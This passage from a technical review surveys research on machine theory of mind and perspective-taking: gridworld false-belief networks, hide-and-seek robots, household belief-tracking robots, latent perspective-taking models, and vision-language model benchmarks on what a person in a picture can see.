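Michelson and colleagues generated 47,040 trials, with and without an opponent, covering every combination of true belief, false belief and no belief about the two treats. They trained a network with a memory to identify the best box, giving it the correct answers instead of rewards. When its training included every kind of trial, it was right at least 97% of the time. When it was trained only on the trials without an opponent and those in which the opponent knew where both treats were, it did not generalize well to opponents that were unaware or mistaken. It did well when the small treat was still the right choice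 and badly otherwise, as if it had learned to take the small treat whenever an opponent was present.

That failure is partly due to the training, because a network trained only on fully informed opponents has no evidence of how an uninformed one behaves. ToMnet's training contained such evidence even without swaps, since its agents could see only a few squares. A follow-up by Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda, *Leveraging first-person experience to infer third-person beliefs in a competitive gridworld task*, therefore added simple cases of unawareness to the training and kept the false beliefs for the test.

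They also divided the task into modules. One determines when the wall blocks the opponent's view, another what the opponent then believes, and another which box the opponent will choose. With hand-written rules in every module, the program made no mistakes. The researchers then replaced one module at a time with a neural network that learned only from whether the player's final choice was right. After training on the simpler cases, the module for the opponent's beliefs also worked on false beliefs, but the module for the opponent's view did not. With that module, the player's accuracy on the hardest set, which includes the false beliefs, was only 40% to 52%, compared with 20% for guessing.

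The network could thus learn the update U in b̂ₜ = U(b̂ₜ₋₁, ôₜ) from limited experience, but not how to estimate the observation ôₜ. Training probably didn't rule out several wrong ways of interpreting the wall because they also led to the right box in the simpler trials. The problem can't be that the opponent's view is hard to compute, since the input marks the wall explicitly.

Michelson and colleagues also tried using the same network for the player's and the opponent's perception and beliefs, much as Leonardo's designers reused the robot's own code, but this did not consistently help. The player sees every event, so it has no experience of missing one. Randomly blanking out its view during training improved one module but did not solve the problem.

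### A path predicted as a picture

Labash's network received the positions of the agents and the food in a grid, but a camera supplies only pixels. In *Visual behavior modelling for robotic theory of mind*, Chen, Vondrick and Lipson (2021) tested whether an observer could predict another robot's behaviour from pixels alone.

Researchers at Columbia University put a small wheeled robot on a television screen laid flat, which displayed green dots as food, and used a red cardboard box as an obstacle. The observer was a neural network that received an overhead image of 64 by 64 pixels and produced another image of the same size, meant to show the robot's whole path as a dark smear, with any food it had eaten erased. To make the training targets, the researchers merged all the frames of a video into one picture by keeping the darkest value of each pixel. The network has twelve layers, which first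 compress the image and then expand it, and training reduced the average squared difference between its output pixels and the correct ones. Nothing in its training identified green as food or the dark disc as a robot.

In the first experiment, the robot drove to the food in a straight line, with one bend or in a zigzag, or stayed still if the box hid the food. The observer network succeeded in 98.5% of cases on average. A prediction counted as a success if its path came within one robot's width of the food, so a path of the wrong shape could still pass. For the three moving behaviours, the input also showed the first half of the path, so the network mainly had to complete it. When it received only the starting image, it drew either a blur or one of the possible routes.

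The second experiment bears more directly on perspective-taking. It used two pieces of food, and the robot always drove to the nearest one it could see. *Supporting Material for Visual Behavior Modelling for Robotic Theory of Mind* (Chen, Vondrick and Lipson) gives the success rates and the number of test images.

| Scenes used in training | Nearest food visible to the robot | Nearest food hidden from the robot |
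|---|---|---|
| nearest food always visible | 97.30% of 667 | 56.82% of 88 |
| half visible, half hidden | 98.21% of 669 | 100% of 88 |

Training only on the first kind of scene did not require the observer to distinguish "the nearest food" from "the nearest food the robot can see". But if it had always predicted that the robot would go to the nearest food, it should have failed on nearly all the hidden cases. It may have learned that the robot's path never crossed a red box. Once its training included hidden cases, it predicted them all correctly. When the researchers moved the box to block the other piece of food, the prediction changed to match.

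The higher score on the hidden cases, which *ToP-ToM* remarked on, could easily be due to chance. At the error rate of the visible cases, 88 images would produce no errors about one time in five. Most of the errors on the visible cases were flaws in drawing, such as a path with a gap. The 88 images may also come from fewer than 88 distinct scenes, because the researchers enlarged their test sets about tenfold with flipped copies.

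In what Chen and colleagues call a false-belief test, the robot is ignorant of the hidden food but has no false belief about it, because it never saw the food and nothing moved. The observer trained only on visible cases makes the mistaken assumption, because it has the wrong rule for the robot. The robot has no camera, so its program calculates whether a straight line from the robot's centre to the food crosses the box. An observer that learns this line-of-sight rule can fully determine the robot's view without a record of the past.

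The obstacle makes this a better test of level 1 perspective-taking than the food competition, because the direction the target faces is no longer enough to determine what it can see. But the observer's skill depended on how the scene looked. The observer coped with larger and smaller objects, did worse when the researchers shifted the colours of the food or the box 40% of the way towards each other, and failed at 60%. It also had a complete view from above, which a robot on the ground would not have.

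### A hider that predicts the seeker's view

In *Visual Perspective Taking for Opponent Behavior Modeling*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), also at Columbia, built a hiding robot that predicts what the seeker will see. The Naval Research Laboratory's robot had learned hide-and-seek without taking this into account. Two small robots start face to face in an arena 1.2 metres square with three obstacles. The hider has its own position, but it gets the seeker's position only when the seeker is in its camera's view. Its software turns that view into an overhead map, with the areas the hider can't see shown in blue.

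The hider then chooses where to go as follows:

1. It considers 121 places in the arena and plans a route to each with a standard path-finding program.
2. It draws each route as two images, one showing how often the route passes through each point and the other showing in what order.
3. A neural network combines these with the hider's current map and predicts the seeker's map at a chosen later moment, including where the seeker will be and which areas it will see.
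4. A second network looks at each predicted map and judges whether the seeker has caught the hider. It does this for every tenth step, and the number of times it answers yes is the risk of that route.
5. The hider drives to the place with the lowest risk.

The whole calculation takes up to 1.4 seconds. The researchers trained the first network on 1,000 runs with the real robots, using the seeker's actual view as the correct answer. The seeker usually caught a randomly moving hider within 20 to 30 steps, too soon to provide good training data, so they recorded a person steering the hider 100 times and replayed those routes from other starting points.

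On the real robots, the system judged correctly in 88.39% of cases whether the seeker would catch the hider. The simulation allowed a comparison with simpler designs:

| What the system predicts or uses | Correct in simulation |
|---|---|
| the seeker's future view, with the route drawn as images | 88.45% |
| the seeker's future view, with the route given as a list of numbers | 82.98% |
| the hider's own future view | 76.61% |
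| no future view, only the hider's route and destination | 76.40% |

Predicting the seeker's view worked better than predicting the hider's own view, but nearly half of the advantage came from how the route was drawn. Without knowing how often the seeker caught the hider in these tests, we can't easily say how much better the lowest scores are than guessing. The system chose the safer of two places about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy fell only to 73% when it had to look 350 steps ahead, although in training it had looked no more than 200 steps ahead. Chen and colleagues show examples of successful hiding but do not report how often the hider escaped over complete games.

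The predicted map gives the level 1 answer for every point in the arena, but not the level 2 answer. A line of sight is again enough to work out the level 1 answer for a single moment. The game goes further than the food tests because a seeker that loses the hider drives to where it last saw the hider and then explores. If the hider has moved on, the seeker acts like Sally going to the basket. To predict this, the network has to work out where along the planned route the hider will drop out of view, because the seeker will go there.

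That still requires only the rule that agents go where they last saw something. The network has no separate output for where the seeker thinks the hider is, and the researchers did not score the moments after a loss of sight separately, so there could be many mistakes in those cases despite the 88% average. The seeker also followed one fixed program, so a network could learn to predict this seeker without being able to predict a different one.

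### Working out where an opponent is heading

More recent work on such games has concentrated on the opponent's goals. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, reversed the roles. Their robot is the seeker and a person controls the hider. The group includes Brian Scassellati, who built Cog. The robot keeps a probability for each strategy the hider might be following and updates it by Bayes' rule, as in inverse planning. It also tries to drive the hider to places where the strategies call for different moves. It rates each place s by

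M(s) = Σ D(πᵢ, πⱼ)

where πᵢ is the set of probabilities for the hider's next move under strategy i, D measures how much two such sets differ, and the sum covers all pairs of strategies. Suppose two strategies are equally likely. If both take the hider left at a junction, watching it go left reveals nothing. If one goes left 90% of the time and the other 10%, the same move raises the first strategy's probability from 0.5 to 0.9. In simulation, this seeker caught the hider sooner than one that explored at random or one that simply chased the hider whenever it was visible. The method assumes that the robot has a complete list of strategies and that the person sticks to one of them.

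*When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (Petran and Edelkamp, 2026) returned to competition for food, now with both agents able to see only part of the grid. Its agent includes a network that predicts which piece of food the opponent is heading for. Once the opponent reaches some food, the program labels that spot as the opponent's goal for the preceding steps, and the network learns from these labels. Agents with this network always trained successfully, while agents without it sometimes failed to learn a usable strategy in three of the four settings that used the simplest form of training.

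Petran and Edelkamp blanked out the prediction after training to find out where the benefit came from. On a map crowded with food, the agent kept its advantage, so the prediction had mainly helped it learn. On a map with scattered food, the agent relied on the prediction during play, and relied on it more when it could see less. The agent also kept its advantage against a new opponent that was looking for food, but lost it against one that could see everything and pursued the agent, because that opponent was heading for the agent's own position.

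## When the robot sees only part of the scene

Most of the observers described so far had more information than the people or programs they were modelling. Leonardo had ten motion-capture cameras, Pepper treats its own record as the truth, and ToMnet saw the whole maze. A robot in a house usually has one camera and sees one room at a time. It misses things that a person sees, so it may lack the facts it needs to work out what the person believes, or have them wrong.

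Suppose the robot, not Sally, leaves the room while the marble is in the basket. When it returns, it estimates a 0.2 probability that Anne has moved the marble to the box. If she did, there is a 0.9 probability that Sally saw her do it.

| Where the marble is | What Sally believes | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| basket | basket | 0.80 |
| box | box | 0.18 |
| box | basket | 0.02 |

The robot is unsure where the marble is, but it can be 98% sure that Sally is right about it, provided it estimates the marble's location and Sally's belief together. If it treated the two as independent, it would combine a 0.2 chance that the marble is in the box with a 0.18 chance that Sally thinks so, and get a 31% chance that she is wrong. A robot that assumed the marble was still where it last saw it would do even worse, because if Sally correctly reached for the box, the robot would tell her that the marble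 was in the basket.

Sally's behaviour is also evidence about where the marble is. If she wants it and has a 95% chance of going where she believes it is, then seeing her walk to the box raises the probability that the marble is there from 0.2 to 0.81. Roboticists call this using people as sensors. *Multi-Agent Variational Occlusion Inference Using People as Sensors* (2021) gives the example of a driver who sees another car brake sharply and infers that there may be a pedestrian out of view.

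Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011) gives the problem a general form, the interactive POMDP. In an ordinary POMDP, an agent assigns a probability to each state of the world. In an interactive POMDP, it assigns one to each pair (w, m), where w is a state of the world and m is a model of the other agent, including what that agent believes, wants and can perceive. According to *Individual Planning in Agent Populations* (2015), the memory and computation needed to update these probabilities grow exponentially. Practical systems therefore simplify, for instance by keeping a single best guess or drawing a limited number of samples.

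### Following someone through a rearranged house

Jack Kolb and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology chose the single best guess. In *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, a person comes home to find that most of the objects in the house have moved. A robot follows the person around and estimates where they now think everything is. The robot has a colour camera with a depth sensor, knows its own position, and starts with a map of the tidy house. It assumes that the person remembers the same map. It then works as follows:

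1. A detection program, OWLv2, finds objects that match a written description, such as "blue cup". A second program, SAM2, traces their outlines. The depth sensor supplies the distance, which the robot converts into a position in the house.
2. The robot matches the objects it sees to the ones it remembers. Within each class, such as cups, it picks the matching with the smallest total distance and moves the remembered objects to their new positions.
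3. If the person is in view, another pair of programs locates their joints in three dimensions. The robot takes the direction in which the hips and shoulders face as the direction of gaze, because the angle of the head is hard to measure from across a room.
4. It lists the objects in its own record that fall within the person's field of view, and draws a straight line from the person to each one. If the line hits a wall, it removes the object from the list. This step is ray casting.
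5. If the person has been out of sight, the robot uses A*, a standard path-finding program, to guess how they got from where it last saw them to where they are now. It repeats step 4 at each point along that path.
6. It updates its record of the person's beliefs with the listed objects, using the same matching rule as in step 2.

Steps 4 and 6 filter perception through the person's view, as Leonardo did, but use ordinary cameras instead of reflective markers, which makes several of the steps approximate. People can turn their heads without turning their shoulders, and both furniture and walls can block their view. Kolb and colleagues ignored furniture because it rarely blocked the view in their tests.

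The width of the field of view is another assumption. Fu, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *In View or Out of View?*, estimate it from what the person does. Their robot considers several viewing angles θ and updates the probability of each after every action a:

b(θ) ∝ P(a | history, θ) × previous b(θ)

Suppose a driver changes lanes only when they see no car in the way. If they pull out in front of a car beside them, it becomes more likely that their field of view is narrow. But the driver could instead be in a hurry, so Fu and colleagues found that a robot has to infer the person's task along with their field of view. Their robot sees the whole scene, so the method addresses uncertainty about the person's view but not about the robot's own.

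At step 4, the household robot's own ignorance limits what it can infer about the person's beliefs. It can add an object to the person's record only if the object is in its own record, and only at the position recorded there. If the person sees a cup in a room that the robot has not entered since the cup moved, the robot will assume that they still believe the cup is in its old place. An earlier system, described in *Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams* (Kolb and Feigh, 2024), made a similar error in a cooking game. A player put down a plate where the robot couldn't see it. The robot still recorded the player as holding the plate, so it estimated that the player believed this too.

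The household record has a location for every object, so it can represent a false belief but not ignorance. The matching rule also uses only objects that the person sees. If someone looks at an empty shelf where they expected a book, the rule does not remove the book from that shelf in the record. Pepper had the same problem with an empty box.

### Measuring the error in metres

To score the estimates, Kolb and colleagues defined a measure called SMCC, for Summed Minimum Cost by Class:

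SMCC(A, B) = Σ_c minCost(A_c, B_c)

A and B are two sets of objects with their locations, such as the person's beliefs and the robot's estimate of them. For each class c, minCost is the smallest total distance needed to pair the objects in A with those in B. Take two cups and a book on a long shelf, with positions in metres from the left end:

| Object | Where the person thinks it is | Where the robot estimates they think it is |
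|---|---|---|
| first cup | 0 | 5 |
| second cup | 5 | 1 |
| book | 2 | 4 |

The cups are interchangeable, so the measure pairs 0 with 1 and 5 with 5, for an error of 1 metre. If the robot had to tell the cups apart, their error would be 5 + 4 = 9 metres. The book's error is 2 metres, so SMCC is 1 + 2 = 3 metres, or 1 metre per object. Kolb and colleagues report the per-object form.

An average distance does not show how many false beliefs the robot found. An error of 40 centimetres hardly matters on a table, but it could put a cup on the wrong side of a wall. The measure also ignores some false beliefs by design: if someone swaps a person's cup for an identical one, the person is wrong about which cup is theirs, but SMCC counts no error. Designers who care about the difference have to give that cup its own class.

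### Why perfect perception did not help

Kolb and colleagues tested the system in VirtualHome, a household simulator, during a roughly one-minute walk through the rearranged rooms. They then replaced parts of the robot's perception with perfect information from the simulator. The table shows most of the combinations.

| Object detection | Person's pose | Person's unseen path | Mean error per object |
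|---|---|---|---|
| camera | camera | A* guess | 0.356 m |
| camera | camera | no guess | 0.345 m |
| camera | camera | perfect | 0.344 m |
| perfect | camera | A* guess | 0.359 m |
| camera | perfect | A* guess | 0.347 m |
| perfect | perfect | A* guess | 0.378 m |
| perfect | perfect | no guess | 0.378 m |
| perfect | perfect | perfect | 0.360 m |

The robot's average error was 0.356 metres with its full set of perception programs and 0.360 metres with perfect perception. All the combinations were within 3.5 centimetres of one another, so the differences are too small to mean much.

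Most of the error must therefore come from elsewhere. Some comes from the simulator, VirtualHome, which does not report where a character's camera is pointing. The researchers estimated this from the character's skeleton, and the estimate fluctuates as the character moves, so objects appear to shift even if the robot has identified them perfectly. On a walk through a house where nothing had moved, this produced an error of up to 0.15 metres with perfect perception and up to 0.25 metres without it. The matching rule adds further errors when it pairs a cup with the wrong remembered cup. Perfect detection also helps only with what is in front of the camera, not with a room that the person can see and the robot can't.

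Guessing the person's unseen path also made no clear difference. The robot was following the person, so it probably missed little of the path. A robot doing its own work would lose sight of people far more often, and this test doesn't show how well guessing would work then.

The robot's error in estimating the person's beliefs was much smaller than the distance between those beliefs and the truth. An observer that knew where everything was and assumed the person knew too would be wrong by exactly that distance, so tracking the person's beliefs worked better than assuming they were correct.

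But the person in these tests was a simulated character who noticed everything in view and updated its beliefs with the same matching rule as the robot. The experiment therefore measures how well the robot estimated the observation ôₜ in b̂ₜ = U(b̂ₜ₋₁, ôₜ), not whether its update rule U is right. Kolb and colleagues also ran the system on a real robot, a Stretch RE2, but only as a demonstration. They point out that nobody has collected a dataset of what real people believe about their surroundings in a realistic home or workplace, which a proper test would require.

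### What people say they know

The nearest substitute is the cooking game, in which Kolb and Feigh had 30 people make soup with a computer-controlled partner in a kitchen drawn as a grid. The players saw only a half-circle in front of them. Every 30 seconds the game stopped and they answered two multiple-choice questions, such as where the closest tomato was or how many more soups the team could make. The researchers later replayed the games and used the belief tracker to predict the answers, varying how much the robot could see.

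Even when the robot saw everything, its predictions scored only 55% to 75% on average against the players' answers. Reducing its view did not lower the scores significantly. Kolb and Feigh take this as a sign that their tracker copes well with missing information. But the true state of the kitchen matched the players' answers about as well as the predictions did, which suggests another explanation. Players soon saw most of the changes that mattered, so they had few false beliefs like Sally's, and their mistakes came from not noticing or not remembering what had been in front of them. A tracker that assumes perfect perception can't predict such mistakes, no matter how much the robot sees.

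### Choosing what to mention

In the household study, the robot also used its estimate to offer reminders. It listed every object whose position in its own record was too far from every object of the same class in the person's record. Qwen2.5-32B, a language model small enough to run locally, then picked the ones that mattered for an activity such as washing the dishes. The researchers compared its choices with a list they had written by hand, using precision (the share of chosen objects that were relevant) and recall (the share of relevant objects that were chosen).

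| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All objects in one prompt, with step-by-step reasoning | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| One object per prompt, with step-by-step reasoning | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| One object per prompt, yes or no | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| Small text classifier (DeBERTa-v3) | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Random choice | 0.08 | 0.50 |

The wording of the prompt greatly changed what the robot mentioned. For every 100 relevant objects that had been moved, the first prompt would lead it to mention 86, along with about 68 irrelevant ones. The second would lead it to mention 41, along with about 12 irrelevant ones. Kolb and colleagues prefer the second because they expect people to mind a useless reminder more than a missing one, but they did not ask any people. The scores also measure only whether the objects were relevant to the activity, not whether the person was mistaken about them.

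### Pooling several cameras

A robot with a limited view can combine it with views from other cameras. *Joint Inference of States, Robot Knowledge, and Human (False-)Beliefs* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2020) merges videos from four cameras. The system builds a graph of people and objects for each camera, a joint graph for the whole scene, and a graph of what each person believes. It searches for the joint graph that best explains all the videos, favouring graphs in which an object keeps its colour and material, is in the same place from every angle, and moves only if someone is carrying it.

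The last rule helps when a hand or a body hides a cup. The system located cups correctly in 88% of 2,000 queries when it took people's handling of objects into account, and in 82% when it did not. For cups that people had handled three times, the figures were 82% and 75%.

The researchers tested the system with 200 questions about where a person thought a particular cup was. Several cups looked alike, so one person could take a cup away and another person could leave its double in its place. The owner would then mistake the double for their own cup, a kind of mistake that SMCC does not account for. The system answered 81% of these questions correctly, compared with 39% for choosing at random among cups that looked the same. On 100 questions about simpler scenes filmed by one camera, it got 93% right when the person had a false belief and 94% when the belief was true.

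Yuan and colleagues estimate a person's beliefs crudely. The belief graph contains whatever the camera saw when the person was last in view, and they assume the person keeps those beliefs until they get new information. The system does not check which way the person was facing, so it would include everything on a table in the beliefs of someone with their back to it. In these scenes, the camera's view was a fair substitute for the person's because people in a room generally knew what was in it.

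### Imagining what the person can see

Adding cameras doesn't help when the robot has to act on something that no camera shows. Suppose a robot is holding up a tabletop while a person guides a peg into a hole underneath. The robot can't see the hole, but it can infer that the person can and ask them how far to move. To do this, it has to represent that the person knows something it doesn't. The household tracker can't do that, because it fills in the person's record from its own.

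*Latent Emission-Augmented Perspective-Taking (LEAPT) for Human-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Lim and colleagues, 2023) presents a system trained to infer what a person sees when the robot sees only part of the scene. The group, at the National University of Singapore, began with a latent state-space model, which assumes that the world has a hidden state that changes over time and produces what the camera records. "Latent" means that nobody defines the state in advance. Instead, a neural network learns to represent it as a list of numbers, which the network can turn back into an image.

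During training, the network receives images from the robot's own camera and images that show everything relevant to the task. After training, it receives only the images from the robot's camera. Standard models perform poorly with this limited view. If a drill is equally likely to be in the left or the right box, the single image with the smallest average error shows half a drill in each. Chen and colleagues found that standard models did produce blurry averages like this and were overconfident about them.

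They therefore split the state into two parts. The first, s, holds what the robot can observe, and the second, h, holds what it can't. In training, one network reads h from the complete image, while another has to predict h from s and the past. The training reduces the difference between the two:

KL[ q(hₜ | complete images) ‖ p(hₜ | sₜ, past) ]

The second network learns to spread its probability over all the hidden states that fit what the robot can see. When the complete images are no longer available, the robot draws samples from this network. It estimates a person's beliefs in four steps:

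1. It draws one possible state of the world, s and h together, from its own belief.
2. It turns that state into a complete image of the scene.
3. From this image and the person's position, it generates what the person would see. This is level 2 perspective-taking.
4. It feeds the imagined views into a copy of its own model, which returns what someone who had seen them would believe.

Repeating the steps gives a range of possible worlds, each paired with what the person would believe in it. This is a sampled version of the marble table, in which each row pairs a state of the world with what Sally thinks. The robot learns the third step by practising on the views it had from different positions as it moved around. Like Leonardo, the robot assumes that the person's mind works the same way as its own.

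The false-belief test uses two boxes and a drill. Only the person can see inside the boxes. The person looks, then walks away, and the robot may switch the boxes while the person is gone.

| Where the person saw the drill | Boxes switched | Where the drill is now | What the person believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | no | left | left |
| right | no | right | right |
| left | yes | right | left |
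| right | yes | left | right |

The robot never learns which side the drill was on, but if it has switched the boxes, it can be certain that the person is wrong. Unlike Sally's observers, who always knew where the marble was, the robot can't detect the mistake by comparing the person's belief with the facts. To score the robot fairly, the researchers checked whether the belief in each imagined world agreed with what the person had seen in that world.

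The paper compares four versions trained on the same data. Two read past observations with a GRU, a network that takes in a sequence one step at a time, and a third uses a transformer, a newer design. The fourth, Baseline-D, is the same as the first version but without its probabilities.

| Version | Hidden state | Result on the false-belief test |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline-S (GRU) | one part, with probabilities | missed the false belief when the boxes were switched |
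| Baseline-D | one part, without probabilities | missed it too |
| LEAPT-GRU | two parts, with probabilities | closer to the correct beliefs than the baselines |
| LEAPT-Transformer | two parts, with probabilities | closer to the correct beliefs than the baselines, and the most accurate in most tests overall |

Baseline-S and LEAPT-GRU differ mainly in whether the state has two parts, so the improvement comes from the split and not just from adding probabilities. As described, the test has only the four cases in the table, and the training data consisted of 30 sequences of five steps each. The test shows that the split model can represent this kind of false belief, but not that it would recognise one in a new situation.

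In a second task, the robot's uncertainty should shrink as a person describes an object. The person sees one of six pieces of furniture on a screen that is hidden from the robot. Before the person speaks, the robot should consider all six equally likely. When the person says the object is brown, only a cabinet and a table remain possible, and when they say it is a table, the robot should know which one it is. The transformer version followed this pattern, while Baseline-S kept producing one image, often blurred. Once the person had given all the information, however, the baselines did well and the transformer version remained too uncertain.

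Twelve people then did the furniture task and the tabletop task in virtual reality. The transformer version again came significantly closer to the correct answer than both baselines (p < 0.001). But Chen and colleagues worked out the correct answer from what the participants had said. If someone said "table", the correct answer gave every table equal probability, even though the person was looking at one particular table and had no doubt about it. The study therefore measured whether the robot drew the right conclusions from people's words and did not independently measure what they believed. The participants did not do the false-belief test. The robot also needs to know the person's position at all times, which the household robot could only guess when the person was in another room.

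In *Latent Perspective-Taking via a Schrödinger Bridge in Influence-Augmented Local Models*, Alcedo, Lima and Alami (2026) use a network that converts the robot's own belief directly into an estimate of another agent's belief, without imagined images. It does this by making the smallest adjustment to what it has learned about how the world changes. In early results from a grid world, an agent that had to follow another to an unknown destination received more reward with these estimates than with the other agent's true current beliefs. Alcedo and colleagues' explanation is that their method, unlike the true current belief, takes account of history and looks several steps ahead. The result is better evidence that the estimates help with planning than that they are correct. The method also still assumes that other agents perceive and act as the robot does.

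### Clues from the other half of the kitchen

A robot can also reduce its ignorance by treating its partner as a source of evidence. Groholski, Gu and Gopalan (2026), in *Dynamic Task Allocation with Dialogue*, put two programs in a simulated kitchen divided by a counter. Each sees its own half and the counter, but not the other half. It keeps a probability for each statement about the hidden half, such as that there is a chopping board there, and updates it when something happens that its own actions can't explain:

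- If an object vanishes from the counter, the partner must have taken it, so it is now in the hidden half.
- If a chopped tomato appears on the counter, the hidden half must contain whatever the partner needed to make it.
- If the partner delivers a finished dish, the same reasoning applies to the whole recipe.
- If nothing unexplained happens, the probabilities stay as they were.

Speech provides a second kind of evidence. A partner who says it will make the salad alone presumably has everything a salad requires. A language model estimates how well the words fit each possible division of the work, and the program combines this with the evidence from events:

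new belief ∝ (estimate from events × estimate from speech) / old belief

Both estimates already include the old belief, so the formula divides by it once to avoid counting it twice. Suppose the program gives a 0.5 probability to a chopping board being in the hidden half, and has seen no evidence either way. The partner then says something that fits a plan that requires the board four times as well as it fits a plan that doesn't. The probability that the board is there rises to (4 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / 5 = 0.9.

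Each program speaks when its uncertainty about who is doing what, measured as entropy, exceeds 70% of the maximum. With two possible divisions of the work, it speaks unless it gives one of them a probability above about 0.81.

When both programs could see the whole kitchen, talking made little difference, because each could watch what the other was doing. When each could see only its own half, programs that couldn't talk took on average 58.5% longer than programs that could, or about 18 extra steps. The advantage of talking generally grew with the number of dishes they had to prepare. Groholski and colleagues ran each setting only six times, in two kitchens, and assumed that talking carries no penalty and that messages always arrive.

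As written, the formula never lets a probability rise again once it falls to 0. When the partner passes a chopped tomato across the counter, the program sets the probability that there is one left on the partner's side to 0. That probability would stay at 0 even if the partner later took a chopped tomato back.

The method also assumes that the partner is right. The program assumes that the partner's announced plan is possible and uses it to infer what is in the hidden half. If the partner wrongly thought it still had a clean plate, it would announce a plan that needs one, and the program would wrongly infer that there is one. To avoid this, the program would need a separate estimate of what the partner believes, so that it could treat a remark primarily as evidence of the partner's beliefs and only indirectly as evidence of what is in the kitchen.

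## Vision-language models and another person's viewpoint

The household robot used separate programs to find objects, locate the person's joints and draw lines of sight. A vision-language model might do all of this at once. It is a neural network trained on huge numbers of images and texts that answers questions about a picture in ordinary language. Nobody programs it with a cone of vision or a map of the scene, so anything it works out about another person's view comes from its training. Researchers test this ability much as psychologists do, by showing the model a picture and asking what someone in it can see.

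### One question of each kind

In *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*, Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted a task that psychologists use with adults. The task uses a picture of a room seen from above, with a person in it and a letter or digit on the floor.

The question in a level 1 item is "Can the person see the number or letter?" To answer it, the model has to determine which way the person is facing and whether the symbol is in front of or behind them.

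Some level 2 items ask which number or letter the person sees. A symbol that looks like a "p" in the picture looks like a "d" to a person facing it from the opposite side, so the model has to rotate the symbol by the angle between the two viewpoints. Other level 2 items ask whether the symbol is on the person's left or right, or put one symbol on each side and ask what the person sees on one side.

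Prunty and colleagues generated about 15,000 pictures with the person turned to every angle and gave them to four OpenAI models. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini answer directly, while o3 and o4-mini reason at length first. The columns below give the angle between the person's viewpoint and the camera's, where 0° is a shared view and 180° is an opposite one.

| Question | Model | 0–45° | 45–90° | 90–135° | 135–180° |
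|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the person see the symbol? (level 1) | o4-mini | 99% | 81% | 83% | 98% |
| Which symbol does the person see? (level 2) | GPT-4o-mini | 82% | 51% | 21% | 7% |
| Which symbol does the person see? (level 2) | o4-mini | 45% | 28% | 32% | 57% |
| Which symbol is on the person's left, or right? (level 2) | o3 | 77% | 52% | 27% | 31% |

GPT-4o-mini mostly named the symbol as it looked in the picture, which is correct for a shared view and wrong for an opposite one. The results for o4-mini fit a different shortcut. The symbol needs no change at 0° and only has to be turned upside down at 180°. A model has to work out how far to turn it only at the angles in between, where o4-mini did worst. o4-mini also did poorly at small angles, although it could name the symbols when asked what the picture showed, so it may have turned some symbols that needed no turning. Adults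 are accurate at every angle in this task but take longer as the angle grows.

The models achieved their level 1 scores with the help of an arrow drawn along the person's line of sight. The experimenters added it because, in early trials, the models had trouble telling which way a person seen from above was facing.

### How far the models are behind people

In 2024, vision-language models could hardly do level 1 perspective-taking. In *The 3D-PC*, Linsley, Zhou and colleagues (2024) placed a green camera and a red ball in realistic scenes and asked whether the ball was visible from the camera. People were right 87% of the time. GPT-4 and Gemini scored 52% and Claude 3 scored 50%, about what guessing would give.

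The same researchers trained several hundred image-recognition networks on the task, and many came close to the human score. They then moved the camera and the ball in small steps, so that an object in the middle of the scene gradually blocked the view and then cleared it. The networks did no better than chance on this version, because they had relied on the sizes and positions of the camera and ball instead of the line between them. People still scored 87%, although only three took this version. Aru and colleagues suspected the same kind of shortcut in the food competition.

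The newer *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction* (2025) tests a skill close to level 1, identifying which of several objects a person in a picture is looking at. With two objects, people were right 94% of the time and GPT-5.2 64%. With four, people were right 76% of the time and GPT-5.2 31%, where guessing would give 25%. This task is harder than judging whether an object is in view, because it depends on where the eyes point. Still, an observer that can't tell where someone is looking will often misjudge what they have noticed. At level 1, then, a model from 2025 could come close to perfect on simple drawings with an arrow at favourable angles, but GPT-5.2 still did much worse than humans on pictures of people.

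*LeRF* (Xiao, Jia and colleagues, September 2026) reports the most recent level 2 scores. The first three columns are from OmniSpatial, a benchmark that asks spatial questions from the camera's viewpoint, from that of a person or object in the picture, and from an imagined position. The last column is from ViewSpatial-Bench and covers the direction of objects from a person's position.

| Model | Camera's viewpoint | Viewpoint of a person or object | Imagined viewpoint | Direction from a person |
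|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 81% | 56% | 53% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (high effort) | 84% | 48% | 46% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 47% | 45% | 66% |

Every model scores at least 25 points lower on OmniSpatial when questions require a viewpoint other than the camera's. The last column does show progress, since GPT-4o scored only 44% on the same ViewSpatial-Bench questions in another study.

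*SpatialSkill* (2026) reports that people scored 87% on the perspective-taking questions in City-Cube, a test of reasoning across several views, while the best model tested scored 52%. In *Show, Don't Tell* (2026), people averaged 88% over all spatial tasks and GPT-5.4 averaged 61%. The widest gap on any single task was 51 points, on perspective. The level 2 gap was therefore still large in autumn 2026, at least for the models in these studies.

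### Answering from the camera's viewpoint

The typical mistake is to answer from the camera's position. If a football player faces the camera and the ball is on the left of the picture, the ball is on the player's right, but models often say it is on the player's left. A wrong answer alone doesn't show that the model answered from the camera's position, because it might instead have failed to recognise the ball or mixed up the words "left" and "right".

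The drop in OmniSpatial scores from the camera's viewpoint to other viewpoints counts against both explanations, since questions from the camera's viewpoint also require recognising objects and using spatial words. In *Seeing Through Their Eyes*, Góral, Ziarko and colleagues (2024) tested 12 models and found that how well a model detected objects was a poor guide to how well it took another perspective.

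In *OrientSAM*, Fan, Yin and Li (2026) isolate the error more directly by splitting questions according to whether the answer from the person's viewpoint matches the answer from the layout of the picture. Left and right usually match when the person has their back to the camera, but conflict when the person faces it. A model that can't recognise the objects should do badly on both sets, while one that answers from the camera's viewpoint should fail only where the answers conflict.

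Eight models averaged 64% correct when the camera's and the person's viewpoints gave the same answer, and 40% when the answers conflicted. In the other 60% of conflicting cases, the models gave the camera's answer. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 80% to 46%, so its answers split almost evenly between the two viewpoints when they conflicted.

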